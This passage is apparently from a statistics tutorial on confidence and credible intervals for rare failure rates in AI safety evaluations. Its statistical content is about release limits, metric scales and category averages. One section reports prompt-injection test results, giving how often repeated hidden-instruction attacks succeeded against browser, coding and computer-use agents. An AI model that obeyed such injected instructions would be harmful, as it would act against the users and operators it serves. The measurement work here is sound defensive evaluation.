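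Coverage changes abruptly with the true rate, so two columns aren't enough to rank the methods. If the true rate were 0.6% instead of 0.7%, the Jeffreys coverage would be 91.8% and the normal coverage 79.8%. Coverage also changes abruptly with the number of items. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives an example that could easily be a safety test. With a true rate of 0.5%, the normal interval's coverage rises to 94.5% at 591 items and drops to 79.2% at 592. The extra item moves the upper end of the interval for a single failure from just above 0.5% to just below it. The interval then misses the true rate whenever there is exactly one failure, which happens in about 15% of all evaluations. The textbook advice that the normal interval is safe once n is large doesn't prevent these drops.

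For up to 40 items, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval and consider the choice a matter of taste. Above 40, they find these two and the Agresti–Coull interval about equally good, and they prefer Agresti–Coull because it is easiest to explain. At the 95% level, it is roughly the normal interval computed after adding two failures and two passes to the data. They also find that the shortest credible interval under the Jeffreys prior is harder to compute than the equal-tailed one and has worse coverage.

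Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative". Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, showed that its coverage guarantee makes it wider than the Jeffreys interval by about 1/n on average, almost regardless of the true rate or the confidence level. For 500 prompts the difference is 0.2 percentage points, which matches the table. An evaluator who wants an interval 5 percentage points wide needs about 40 more prompts with Clopper–Pearson than with Jeffreys.

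The upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is a quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k), and the lower end is a quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1). The Jeffreys interval uses Beta(k + 1/2, n − k + 1/2) for both ends. Its parameters are halfway between those of the other two distributions, so the Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper–Pearson interval. Brown and colleagues explain the 1/2 as a correction for counts being whole numbers. At a true rate of 2%, the probability of four or fewer failures in 500 is 2.8%, including 1.8% for exactly four. Counting only half of that 1.8% reduces the total to 1.9%, which is close to the Jeffreys exceedance probability of 1.7%. Thulin points out an algebraic error in their argument but reaches a similar view of the Jeffreys interval from his own formulas.

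### Simulated AI evaluations

Two groups have compared interval methods on simulated AI evaluations. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies from a flat distribution between 0 and 1. For each accuracy they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 evaluations. They computed intervals at 100 stated levels between 80% and 99.5% and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy.

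The normal and bootstrap intervals fell short of their stated coverage, and the Clopper–Pearson intervals exceeded it. The Wilson intervals and the credible intervals from a flat prior did well at every size. Bowyer and colleagues recommend both, but did not test the Jeffreys prior in this comparison. An analyst can use that prior in the paper's published code by changing each of the two ones in the beta distribution to one half.

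The success of the flat prior is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same flat distribution that they used as the prior. The posterior is then the correct distribution of the true accuracy among all evaluations with the observed score, so a 95% credible interval contains the true value in exactly 95% of evaluations on average. The same would be true of Jeffreys intervals if the true rates came from Beta(1/2, 1/2). The simulation is still informative about the other methods, which don't have this advantage.

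In an appendix, Bowyer and colleagues tested what happens when the prior is wrong. They kept the flat prior but drew the true accuracies from distributions centred on 50%, 83% and 17%. They also ran 3,000 simulated evaluations at each of three fixed accuracies, 50%, 80% and 95%. The credible intervals were too wide in the smallest evaluations, but the problem faded quickly as questions were added. That is reassuring for a capability test, but the lowest fixed failure rate they tried was 5% (an accuracy of 95%), and the 500-prompt suite concerns rates between about 0.3% and 2%.

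Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, looked for the best default methods for evaluations with 15 to 100 items and built them into the *evalstats* software package. The simulations used random subsets of real benchmark results and artificial data, including deliberately awkward cases such as scores that are mostly zero. Arawjo judged each method by its average coverage, its worst coverage and a combined score that penalises wide intervals and intervals that miss the true value. The package uses the Wilson interval for a single pass rate. Bootstrap intervals were overconfident nearly everywhere, and Arawjo strongly advises against them below 100 items.

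The bootstrap can be unreliable when failures are rare, even with more than 100 items. In the table above, the bootstrap interval for 500 items covers a true rate of 0.7% only 85.5% of the time. The bootstrap resamples only the results that the evaluator observed. A model with a 0.7% error rate has a 13% chance of failing at most once in 500 prompts, and the bootstrap interval then ends below the true rate.

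### Upper bounds

Release rules usually concern only the upper end of the interval. Liu and Kott's *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* explains that a method with good two-sided coverage can still do badly at one end, because its errors there can be offset by its errors at the other. The Wilson interval, for example, is too cautious at its upper end and not cautious enough at its lower end. With 500 prompts and a true rate of 0.7%, it misses the true rate 2.6% of the time, and in every miss the whole interval lies above the true rate.

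Liu and Kott computed the coverage of one-sided 95% bounds for samples of 30. The Jeffreys bound worked well for true rates between 20% and 80% but had large drops in coverage near 0 and 1. Thulin, citing a 2005 study by T. Tony Cai, says the one-sided Jeffreys bound has good coverage. Both descriptions can be right, because the drops are narrow and have little effect on an average over all possible rates. The drops matter much more for an evaluator whose models all have low error rates.

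Cai designed a bound that corrects for the skew of the binomial distribution at low rates. Liu and Kott found that its coverage was close to 95% almost everywhere, though it also dropped to 88% near the edge. The coverage of the Clopper–Pearson bound never fell below 95% and was often well above it.

### No failures at all

The drop near 0 comes from evaluations in which the model never fails. Suppose it passes all 300 prompts in a suite. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run would have a probability of exactly 5%:

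(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

Taking logarithms gives a simple approximation to the bound. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and log(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, so the bound is close to 3/n, or 1% for 300 prompts. Turpin, Patin and colleagues compare this "rule of three" with the exact formula and refine it in *A modified rule of three for the one-sided binomial confidence interval*.

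With no failures, the 95% upper bound under the Jeffreys prior is about 1.92/n. The posterior density at small p is close to a constant times p^(−1/2)e^(−np), so 2np is distributed approximately as the square of a standard normal variable, which is below 1.96², or 3.84, with probability 95%. Dividing 3.84 by 2n gives the bound. For 300 prompts it is 0.64%, about a third lower than the exact bound.

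| Method | One-sided 95% upper bound after 0 failures in 300 | Coverage for true rates just above that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, bootstrap | 0% | 0% |
| Jeffreys | 0.64% | 85% |
| Cai | 0.68% | 87% |
| Wilson | 0.89% | 93% |
| Flat prior on p | 0.99% | 95% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.99% | 95% |
| Rule of three | 1.00% | 95% |

The last column is calculated as follows. If the true error rate is just above 0.64%, a model has a 14.7% chance of passing all 300 prompts. The Jeffreys bound is then 0.64%, which is below the true rate. A single failure would raise the bound to 1.30%, so the bound is too low only when the model passes every prompt, and the coverage is 85.3%. If the true rate is just below 0.64%, every possible bound is above it and the coverage is 100%. As the true rate rises above 0.64%, passing every prompt becomes less likely and the coverage recovers. It is back at 95% for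 a true rate of 0.99%, then drops to 90% just above 1.30%, where the bound is also too low after one failure.

Wang proves in *Exact confidence coefficients of confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that, under some conditions, an interval method's coverage is always lowest at one of the endpoints it can produce. An evaluator can then find the lowest coverage by checking only those endpoints. Adding prompts moves this low point to a different true error rate but doesn't remove it. With 3,000 prompts, the Jeffreys interval's coverage still falls to 85%, now at a true rate of 0.064%.

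Two-sided intervals have a milder version of the same problem. Thulin found that with 250 items and true rates between 1% and 99%, the lowest coverage of the 95% Jeffreys interval is about 88%, compared with about 93% for the Wilson interval. Coverage is this low at a true rate of 1%, because the Jeffreys interval has an upper end of 0.999% when there are no failures (probability 8.1%) and a lower end above 1% when there are six or more (probability 4.1%). Even with 2,000 items, neither method's lowest coverage was above 94%.

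Brown and colleagues suggest repairing the Jeffreys interval by using the Clopper–Pearson upper end when there are no failures and setting the lower end to 0 when there is exactly one. For 300 prompts with no failures, this raises the upper end of the 95% interval from 0.83% to 1.22%. Making the first change to the one-sided bound raises its lowest coverage at small error rates from 85% to 90%. But the repaired interval no longer comes from a single posterior, so an analyst who uses it can't consistently quote the Jeffreys exceedance probability as well.

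### When to use the exact bound

The Jeffreys bound is lower than the exact one because the Jeffreys prior puts a lot of weight on very small error rates. It gives a probability of 5.1% to rates below 0.64% and 1.3% to rates between 0.64% and 0.99%, so the lower range is four times as probable as the higher one before the test. A clean run can't correct this weighting if it is wrong, since models in both ranges often pass all 300 prompts. The exceedance probability is just as sensitive to the choice of prior. After a clean run, the probability that the true rate is above 1% is 1.4% under the Jeffreys prior and 4.9% under the flat prior on p.

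The choice of bound also affects how many prompts the developer has to run. If there are no failures, an evaluator needs 191 prompts under the 95% Jeffreys bound, or 299 under the exact one, to show that the error rate is at most 1%. A model whose true rate is exactly 1% has a 14.7% chance of passing the shorter test and a 5.0% chance of passing the longer one. A developer who runs the smallest suite that the Jeffreys bound allows will therefore release borderline models about three times as often as the 5% implied by a 95% bound.

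The exact bound is therefore better when a regulator or customer wants a guarantee that a model at the limit will pass at most 5% of the time, whatever its true error rate. Thulin notes that some regulators require exact intervals. He also considered making the Jeffreys interval safe by raising its stated level until its lowest coverage reaches 95%, but found that the adjusted interval usually needs more data than Clopper–Pearson. The exact bound is also safer when the model has no failures and nobody can defend the extra weight the prior gives to very low rates.

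A developer who wants a probability as well as a near-guarantee can use the flat prior. Its upper bound equals the exact bound for a suite with one extra pass, so for 300 prompts the flat-prior and exact bounds differ by less than 0.01 percentage points. The flat prior still depends on the choice of scale, but it errs on the cautious side for an upper bound on a rare failure.

The Jeffreys calculation makes more sense when the model has failed several times and the developer has to weigh the risk of release against its benefits, because that requires an exceedance probability, not just a confidence bound. With 4 failures in 500, both methods would allow release, since the one-sided exact bound is 1.82% and the Jeffreys bound is 1.68%, both below the 2% limit. With 5 failures, only the Jeffreys method would allow it. The Jeffreys exceedance probability would be 4.4%, within the 5% tolerance,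 but a model with a true rate of exactly 2% would have a 6.5% chance of 5 or fewer failures, which is too high to pass the exact test. A developer should therefore choose the method before seeing the count.

Thulin defends exact methods partly by arguing that analysts can often be sure a count is binomial, which is rare for a statistical model. They can't be sure of this when the prompts are paraphrases of one another. If failures come in groups, the Clopper–Pearson interval loses its guarantee, and its coverage can fall below 95%, as can that of the other methods.

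## Checking whether the conclusion survives a change of metric

A developer could write its 2% limit as odds of 1 to 49 or as one failure per 50 prompts, and the choice should not affect whether the model passes. The Jeffreys prior leads to the same posterior whichever scale the analyst starts from. But evaluators usually publish an estimate and an interval, not the whole posterior, and some of these summaries still depend on the scale.

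### Quantiles and exceedance probabilities carry over

Let φ = h(p) be the error rate on a new scale, where h always increases with p, as the log-odds do. For any fixed rate c, p is at most c exactly when φ is at most h(c). These are two descriptions of one event, so they have the same probability:

P(φ ≤ h(c) | data) = P(p ≤ c | data)

If c is the 97.5% quantile of p, the right-hand side is 0.975, so h(c) is the 97.5% quantile of φ. The same is true of every other quantile, including the median and both ends of an equal-tailed interval. Subtracting both sides from 1 shows that the exceedance probability also stays the same, provided the analyst converts the limit from p to φ.

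Some metrics, such as the average number of prompts per failure, 1/p, fall as p rises. The reciprocal of the 2.5% quantile of p is therefore the 97.5% quantile of 1/p. Taking reciprocals of the endpoints of an equal-tailed interval for p still gives an equal-tailed interval for 1/p, because the interval leaves out the same probability on each side. However, an upper bound on p becomes a lower bound on 1/p.

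For 4 failures in 500 prompts, the Jeffreys interval for the failure rate is 0.27% to 1.89%, which converts to −5.91 to −3.95 in log-odds and 53 to 370 in prompts per failure. The 2% limit converts to −3.89 and 50, both outside the corresponding intervals. The probability that the failure rate exceeds the limit is 1.7% on all three scales.

The proof works for any posterior, but analysts who start from flat priors on different scales are converting different posteriors. The 95% interval includes the limit under a flat prior on p, but under a flat prior on the log-odds it runs from 0.22% to 1.75% and excludes the limit.

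### Means, modes and highest-density intervals do not

The posterior mean changes with the metric because averaging before converting gives a different result from converting before averaging. The mean of the error rate p is 4.5/501, or 0.90%, which corresponds to 111 prompts per failure. The mean of 1/p is 500/3.5, or 143 prompts per failure, which corresponds to an error rate of 0.70%.

The mode is the point where the posterior density is highest. Changing the scale from p to φ multiplies the density by |dp/dφ|, which varies with p and so moves the peak. On the p scale, the density is proportional to p^3.5(1 − p)^495.5 and peaks at 3.5/499, or 0.70%. On the log-odds scale, the extra factor p(1 − p) raises both exponents by one and moves the peak to 4.5/501, or 0.90%.

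A highest-density interval contains the values with the highest posterior density, up to a total probability of 95%. It is the shortest 95% interval when the density has a single peak, but the shortest interval on one scale is generally not the shortest on another. The table gives each summary of the same Jeffreys posterior, calculated on three scales and converted back to an error rate.

| Scale used for the calculation | Median | Mean | Mode | Equal-tailed 95% interval | Highest-density 95% interval |
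|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, p | 0.83% | 0.90% | 0.70% | 0.27% to 1.89% | 0.19% to 1.73% |
| Log-odds | 0.83% | 0.80% | 0.90% | 0.27% to 1.89% | 0.30% to 2.02% |
| Prompts per failure, 1/p | 0.83% | 0.70% | 1.10% | 0.27% to 1.89% | 0.33% to 2.58% |

The highest-density interval excludes the 2% limit on the first scale but includes it on the other two, so an evaluator who publishes "the 95% credible interval" should say which kind it is. Bowyer and colleagues used quantile-based intervals in their main simulations and tested highest-density intervals separately.

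These differences disappear if the new scale is a straight-line function of p, such as failures per 10,000 prompts or the pass rate, 1 − p. Every summary then converts directly to the new scale.

A mean can still be the right summary if the analyst calculates it on the scale that matters for the decision. A developer who expects a million similar requests and wants to know how many failures to plan for needs the mean of p, which gives about 9,000. Taking the mean of 1/p and converting it back to a failure count would give 7,000, which is too low because the expected number of failures is proportional to p.

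### The normal interval gives two answers

The normal interval depends on the scale because it extends the same distance on each side of the estimate. An interval that is symmetric in p is lopsided in log-odds, and the reverse. To build one on the log-odds scale, the analyst converts the observed rate p̂ and multiplies its standard error by the slope of the log-odds, 1/(p̂(1 − p̂)). The new standard error is

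SE(log-odds) = 1/√(np̂(1 − p̂))

For 4 failures in 500, the log-odds are −4.82 with a standard error of 0.502, giving an interval from −5.80 to −3.84. Converted back to a failure rate, this interval is 0.30% to 2.11%, which includes the limit, unlike the interval built directly on p. Other scales give different intervals.

| Scale on which the analyst adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors | 95% interval, converted to p | Includes 2%? |
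|---|---|---|
| Error rate, p | 0.02% to 1.58% | No |
| Arc length, arcsin √p | 0.21% to 1.77% | No |
| Log-odds | 0.30% to 2.11% | Yes |
| log p | 0.30% to 2.12% | Yes |
| Prompts per failure, 1/p | 0.40% to 33% | Yes |

A developer who wants to release the model and a regulator who wants to stop it could each find a textbook formula that supports them. The log-odds version has the better record for rare failures. With 500 independent prompts and a true rate of 0.7%, it contains the true rate in 94.4% of evaluations, compared with 86.2% for the interval built on p. (The log-odds formula gives no interval when there are no failures, and the 94.4% counts those runs as misses.)

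Working in log-odds also avoids impossible values. Bowyer and colleagues show that for the lower end of the normal interval on p to fall below zero, the observed rate has to be less than 1/(1 + n/z²), where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 500 prompts this threshold is 0.76%, so any result with one, two or three failures gives a negative lower end.

The disagreement between the intervals shrinks as the number of failures grows. With 40 failures in 5,000 prompts, the observed rate is again 0.8%, and the interval is 0.55% to 1.05% when computed on p and 0.59% to 1.09% when computed on log-odds.

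The Jeffreys interval gives the same answer on every scale, but so do the Clopper–Pearson, Wilson and bootstrap intervals. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities, which don't depend on the scale used for the error rate. The Wilson interval keeps every rate for which the squared slope of the log-likelihood, divided by the Fisher information, is at most 1.96². Changing the scale from p to φ multiplies both quantities by (dp/dφ)², so their ratio stays the same. The bootstrap interval is also unaffected because its ends are quantiles of the resampled rates.

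The bootstrap is invariant but has poor coverage when failures are rare, so invariance does not guarantee accuracy. Invariant methods can also disagree. For 4 failures in 500, the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals include the limit but the Jeffreys interval does not, so the analyst still has to choose a method.

### Ten attempts at the same prompt

An attacker can retry an unsuccessful request, so some developers report the chance that the model fails at least once in k attempts. If attempts are independent and each has the same failure probability p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, or 9.6% for p = 1% and k = 10. The ten-attempt rate is then p on another scale. The Jeffreys interval for the 500-prompt suite becomes 2.7% to 17.4% and the limit becomes 18.3%, but the exceedance probability is still 1.7%.

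For repeated attempts at the same prompt, the formula requires every prompt to have the same failure probability and the attempts to be independent. Suppose instead that 1% of prompts always make the model fail and the rest never do. The one-attempt rate is still 1%, and the ten-attempt rate is also 1% because repeating a prompt never changes the outcome. This population has the same p as one that meets the formula's requirements but a different ten-attempt rate, so the ten-attempt rate is a different estimand that p alone does not determine.

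Let θ be the failure probability of a particular prompt, with an average of p over the population. If attempts at that prompt are independent, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is g(θ) = 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ, and the k-attempt rate is the average of g(θ) over all prompts. For k of at least 2, the second derivative of g is −k(k − 1)(1 − θ)ᵏ⁻², which is never positive. The curve is therefore concave, and it lies on or below its tangent at p:

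g(θ) ≤ g(p) + g′(p)(θ − p)

When we average both sides over the prompts, the last term vanishes because the average of θ is p. The average of g(θ) is therefore at most g(p). A concave curve also lies on or above the straight line between its endpoints, here (0, 0) and (1, 1), so g(θ) is at least θ and its average is at least p. Together these give

p ≤ E[1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ] ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The upper limit applies when all prompts are equally difficult, and the lower limit applies when each prompt either always or never causes a failure. For p = 1%, the range is 1% to 9.6% with ten attempts and 1% to 63.4% with a hundred attempts.

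| How an average failure rate of 1% arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| One prompt in 10 fails 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| One prompt in 50 fails half the time, the rest never | 1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| One prompt in 100 always fails, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The formula is correct no matter how much prompts vary, as long as every attempt uses a new prompt drawn independently from the population. The average over prompts then applies to each attempt separately.

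An attacker who changes tactics after each refusal can exceed the upper limit. Suppose that for one prompt in ten, exactly one of ten possible phrasings works. A phrasing picked at random succeeds 1% of the time overall, but an attacker who tries all ten succeeds on 10% of prompts, slightly more than the formula's 9.6%.

### Published rates for repeated attacks

Anthropic reports both kinds of rate for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads while doing a task. In a test of Claude Fable 5.1 as a browser agent, an attacker made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, using attacks developed against an earlier model. With the product's safeguards off, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, or 2.64%. At least one attempt succeeded in 10 of the 110 scenarios, or 9.1%. (No attack succeeded with the strongest safeguards on.)

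The formula would convert the one-attempt rate of 2.64% to a ten-attempt rate of 23.4%, or about 26 scenarios. Using a Jeffreys interval doesn't correct the mistake. If the 1,100 attempts are treated as independent, the interval is 1.8% to 3.7% for one attempt, which the formula converts to 16.7% to 31.5% for ten. The observed ten-attempt rate of 9.1% is well below that range.

The results vary partly because different models answered. When a safety filter blocked a request, the system could pass it to an older Claude model. This happened in 16% of attempts, and those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successes.

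Tests with more attempts show larger gaps. Anthropic tested coding agents with an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model on a Gray Swan benchmark at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The table compares the formula with these figures and with Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 on a newer Gray Swan benchmark.

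| Model and test | Attempts, k | One-attempt rate | k-attempt rate from the formula | Reported k-attempt rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, browser | 10 | 2.64% | 23.4% | 9.1% |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 2.68% | 99.6% | 67.5% |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 10 | 4.7% | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 100 | 4.7% | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 10 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
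| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 15 | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |

Every reported rate lies between the one-attempt rate and the rate the formula predicts, as the inequality requires when attempts at a given target are independent. The formula is nearly right for Opus 5 at ten attempts on the newer benchmark, where rounding of the 0.4% figure could explain the gap. It is badly wrong for Opus 4.5 at a hundred attempts, where it predicts that almost no target will withstand every attempt, but more than a third did.

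The choice of metric can even change which model looks safer. In Anthropic's test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, two of 2,800 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5. Fable 5.1 had the lower rate per attempt but the higher rate per scenario, because the two successful attacks on it were in different scenarios and the five on Opus 5 were all in one. Anthropic considers the difference in the number of successful attempts too small to distinguish from noise. A change of scale alone could not have reversed the order, because an increasing function preserves the order of the rates.

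A reader who has only a one-attempt rate can therefore put limits on the k-attempt rate but can't calculate it, which affects comparisons between developers. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reported attack success at several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 reported a single score and Google published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3.

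### Estimating the k-attempt rate directly

An evaluator who has run k attempts in each scenario can treat each scenario as one trial and count it as a failure if any attempt succeeds. The Jeffreys calculation then applies to the scenario counts. For the browser test, 10 failures in 110 scenarios give the posterior Beta(10.5, 100.5) and a 95% interval of 4.8% to 15.5%. This calculation no longer assumes that attempts within a scenario are independent, though it still assumes that the scenarios are.

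If the evaluator has run each prompt N times and wants the rate for a smaller k, they can use all the runs. For a prompt with c failures, the estimate is

1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k)

This is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain at least one failure, and the evaluator averages it over the prompts. With 3 failures in 20 runs, the estimate for five attempts is 60.1%, compared with 55.6% from putting the observed 15% into the formula. Using the observed rate this way gives estimates that are too low on average, because the formula is concave and the observed rate varies by chance. If k is larger than N, the evaluator can't get an estimate from the runs alone and also needs a model of how θ varies between prompts.

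Tests of mathematics and programming use the same metric under the name Pass@k, with a correct answer in place of a failure. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) argues against it because its rankings are unstable when there are few runs and its variance has no closed-form expression, so evaluators have to rely on methods such as the bootstrap. The paper gives each question its own success probability and recommends ranking models by the posterior mean of the average probability. That average is a reasonable target for comparing mathematical ability. But a developer worried about persistent attackers can't replace the k-attempt rate with an average over single attempts, because the average doesn't measure the risk that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

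### Two checks for a reported metric

1. Is the metric a one-to-one function of p alone? Look for two populations of prompts with the same p but different values of the metric. If they exist, as they do for repeated attempts at the same prompt, the metric is a new estimand and needs its own data or an explicit model. Metrics such as the F1 score and averages over categories also fail this check because they combine several unknown rates.
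2. Which summary did the evaluator report? If the metric passes the first check, medians, other quantiles, equal-tailed intervals and exceedance probabilities from the posterior can be converted directly. For a mean, mode or highest-density interval, go back to the posterior and recalculate on the new scale, unless that scale is a straight-line function of p. For a normal interval, find out which scale the evaluator built it on, then recompute it from the counts with an invariant method.

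## Metrics that combine several unknown rates

Safety suites often cover several categories of harm, each with its own error rate, and evaluators publish an average. Because the average depends on several unknown rates, both default priors have weaker guarantees. The Jeffreys prior still gives the same answer whatever scale the rates are expressed on, but that answer can be badly wrong. The reference prior now depends on which quantity the analyst wants to estimate.

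### Fifty categories without a failure

Suppose a suite has 50 categories of 10 independent prompts each, and a model passes all 500. The analyst wants the average error rate across the categories.

With several parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, and the Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of its determinant. The rule is still invariant, for the same reason as with one parameter. For independent categories, the matrix is diagonal, and the entry for category c is 10/(p_c(1 − p_c)), where p_c is that category's error rate. The determinant is the product of these entries, so the Jeffreys prior is a separate Beta(1/2, 1/2) for each category.

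The result is reasonable for any one category. Ten passes give the posterior Beta(0.5, 10.5), with a mean of 4.5%, a standard deviation of 6.0 percentage points and a 95% upper bound of 17%. The average over 50 categories has the same mean, but its standard deviation is only 6.0/√50, or 0.85 points, because independent errors partly cancel. Its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 6.3%, and the average exceeds 2% with probability above 99.9%.

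Pooling the prompts gives a very different answer. With no failures in 500, the posterior is Beta(0.5, 500.5), with a mean of 0.10% and less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that the rate exceeds 2%.

The first interval is wrong because its lower end is an average error rate of 3%. Even at that rate, the model would have at most a 1 in 4 million chance of passing all 500 prompts, however the rates varied between categories.

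The separate priors add half a failure and half a pass to each category, which gives 25 imaginary failures in 550 prompts, or 4.5%, even though the model had no real failures. Before the test, the average of 50 independent rates drawn from Beta(1/2, 1/2) already has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points. An analyst who claims ignorance about every category is therefore assuming a probability of about 95% that the average lies between 40% and 60%.

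The estimate also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the suite. The table shows the same 500 passes under four divisions.

| Categories | Prompts in each | Posterior mean of the average rate | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.10% | 0.14 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.98% | 0.43 |
| 50 | 10 | 4.5% | 0.85 |
| 500 | 1 | 25% | 1.1 |

Pooling is the right way to estimate the average error rate if the 50 categories are the whole population of interest and carry equal weight. The exact 95% upper bound for 500 passes, 0.60%, then holds for the average even if the categories have very different rates. It does not hold for each category separately, since a category with a 20% error rate has an 11% chance of passing all ten of its tests.

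### Three observations in 1,000 cells

*Overall Objective Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2015) gives a more extreme example. In its multinomial model, each observation falls into exactly one of 1,000 cells, as when an evaluator assigns every failure to one type of harm. There are three observations, two in one cell and one in another. The Jeffreys prior adds half an observation to each cell, or 500 in total. The two cells that contain all the data therefore have a combined posterior probability of (2.5 + 1.5)/503, or about 0.008, and the 998 empty cells share the other 99.2%.

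For independent models with one parameter each, such as the 50 categories, the prior that Berger and colleagues recommend for the individual parameters is the Jeffreys prior. Their statement that they know of no multivariable example in which they would recommend the Jeffreys rule is therefore too broad. In their experience, the prior is either too diffuse or too concentrated in higher dimensions.

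The reference prior does better when only one cell matters. If x of the n observations are in that cell, the reference posterior for its probability is Beta(x + 1/2, n − x + 1/2), the same as if the analyst had merged all the other cells into one. For the cell with two of the three observations, the posterior mean is 62.5%, compared with 0.5% under the Jeffreys prior.

But the analyst needs a different prior for each cell, and the mean probabilities from the 1,000 separate reference posteriors add up to about 126 instead of 1. Sivaganesan (2015), in *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun*, adds the practical objection that switching priors from one parameter to the next is hard to explain and unappealing to users.

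### Three ways to choose a single prior

Berger and colleagues propose three methods for finding one prior that works tolerably well for every quantity of interest.

The simplest approach is to look for a common reference prior, one that the reference rule selects whichever parameter the analyst puts first. It exists if the Fisher information matrix is diagonal and each diagonal entry is a function of its own parameter multiplied by a function of the others. The 50 categories meet this condition, and the common prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2) for each. This prior is good for each category but bad for their average, which it put at 4.5%.

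Berger and colleagues warn that a common prior need not suit every function of the parameters. In one of their examples, many normal means are each measured once with a variance of 1. A flat prior works well for each mean but overestimates the average squared mean by 2, however many means there are. Still, in their rejoinder to comments on the paper, they say their experience strongly supports using a common prior for derived quantities, though they cannot prove that it works in general. The 50-category average is a counterexample. Mendoza and Gutiérrez-Peña (2015), in another *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun*, object that using a common prior when the reference priors all agree is "not really a method", because there was no problem to solve.

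The reference distance method takes a family of candidate priors and selects the one whose posteriors are closest on average, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the separate reference posteriors. For a multinomial with m cells, Berger and colleagues consider priors that add the same amount a to every cell, and find that the best a is about 0.8/m, which they round to 1/m. In the 1,000-cell example, the whole prior then counts as one observation instead of 500, and the two occupied cells get probabilities of about 50% and 25%.

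An analyst could apply this idea to the 50 categories by spreading one imaginary prompt across all of them, which gives each a Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior. The average rate then has a posterior mean of 0.10%, close to the pooled result. But after ten passes, each category would have a 96% probability of an error rate below 0.1%, which is far too confident. This prior therefore suits the average but not the individual categories, the reverse of Beta(1/2, 1/2).

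The main weakness of this method is the choice of candidate family. Mendoza and Gutiérrez-Peña complained that Berger and colleagues give no general guidance on choosing one, and Sivaganesan noted that different families can lead to different priors. In one example, Berger and colleagues added a third quantity of interest to a normal model and found that the usual prior was still nearly optimal. Mendoza and Gutiérrez-Peña replied that this was unsurprising because the family was so narrow, and Berger and colleagues conceded in their rejoinder that the result was probably inevitable.

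The hierarchical method treats the category rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the data. The analyst chooses a family of proper priors with an adjustable parameter, averages the likelihood over the individual rates, and derives a reference prior for the adjustable parameter alone. If many categories have no failures, the common distribution shifts towards zero and lowers the estimate for every category, so the half-failures that separate Jeffreys priors would add to each category no longer accumulate.

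*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) uses a model of this kind to average accuracy over tasks. Each task's accuracy comes from a Beta(α, β) distribution, and α and β have exponential priors with a mean of 10,000. This model would give an average error rate of about 0.2% for the 50 clean categories. The exponential priors look vague but imply that the categories have nearly identical rates. The analyst therefore also has to justify the prior on the variation between categories, as with any group of correlated items.

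The priors in a hierarchical model can also largely determine its conclusion. In a simulation by Longjohn and colleagues, model B was better than model A on one of three tasks and equal on the others. A bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy included zero, while the hierarchical interval correctly favoured B. But the priors were centred on 50% accuracy for A and 52.5% for B, and each counted as much as about 4,000 questions. The task where the models differed had only 200 questions, so most of the support for B came from the priors.

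Sivaganesan notes that treating the parameters as draws from one distribution is not always reasonable. Prompts about biological weapons and prompts that invite mild insults may have little in common, and passing one set is weak evidence about the other. Mendoza and Gutiérrez-Peña object to the shortcut of fixing the adjustable parameter at its most probable value. This reduces the method to standard empirical Bayes, in which the prior depends on the data.

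In their rejoinder, Berger and colleagues recommend a common reference prior if one exists, then a natural hierarchical model, and only then the reference distance method or a geometric average of the separate reference priors. They also accept the criticism that their paper is closer to brainstorming than to a general solution, and say they gave up looking for one after years of work. For a safety suite, this order matters less than what the evaluator wants to know. The pooled count is suited to questions about the average, while a hierarchical model is better for finding weak categories, provided the categories are similar enough that data from one helps estimate the others.

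### Priors for a limited amount of data

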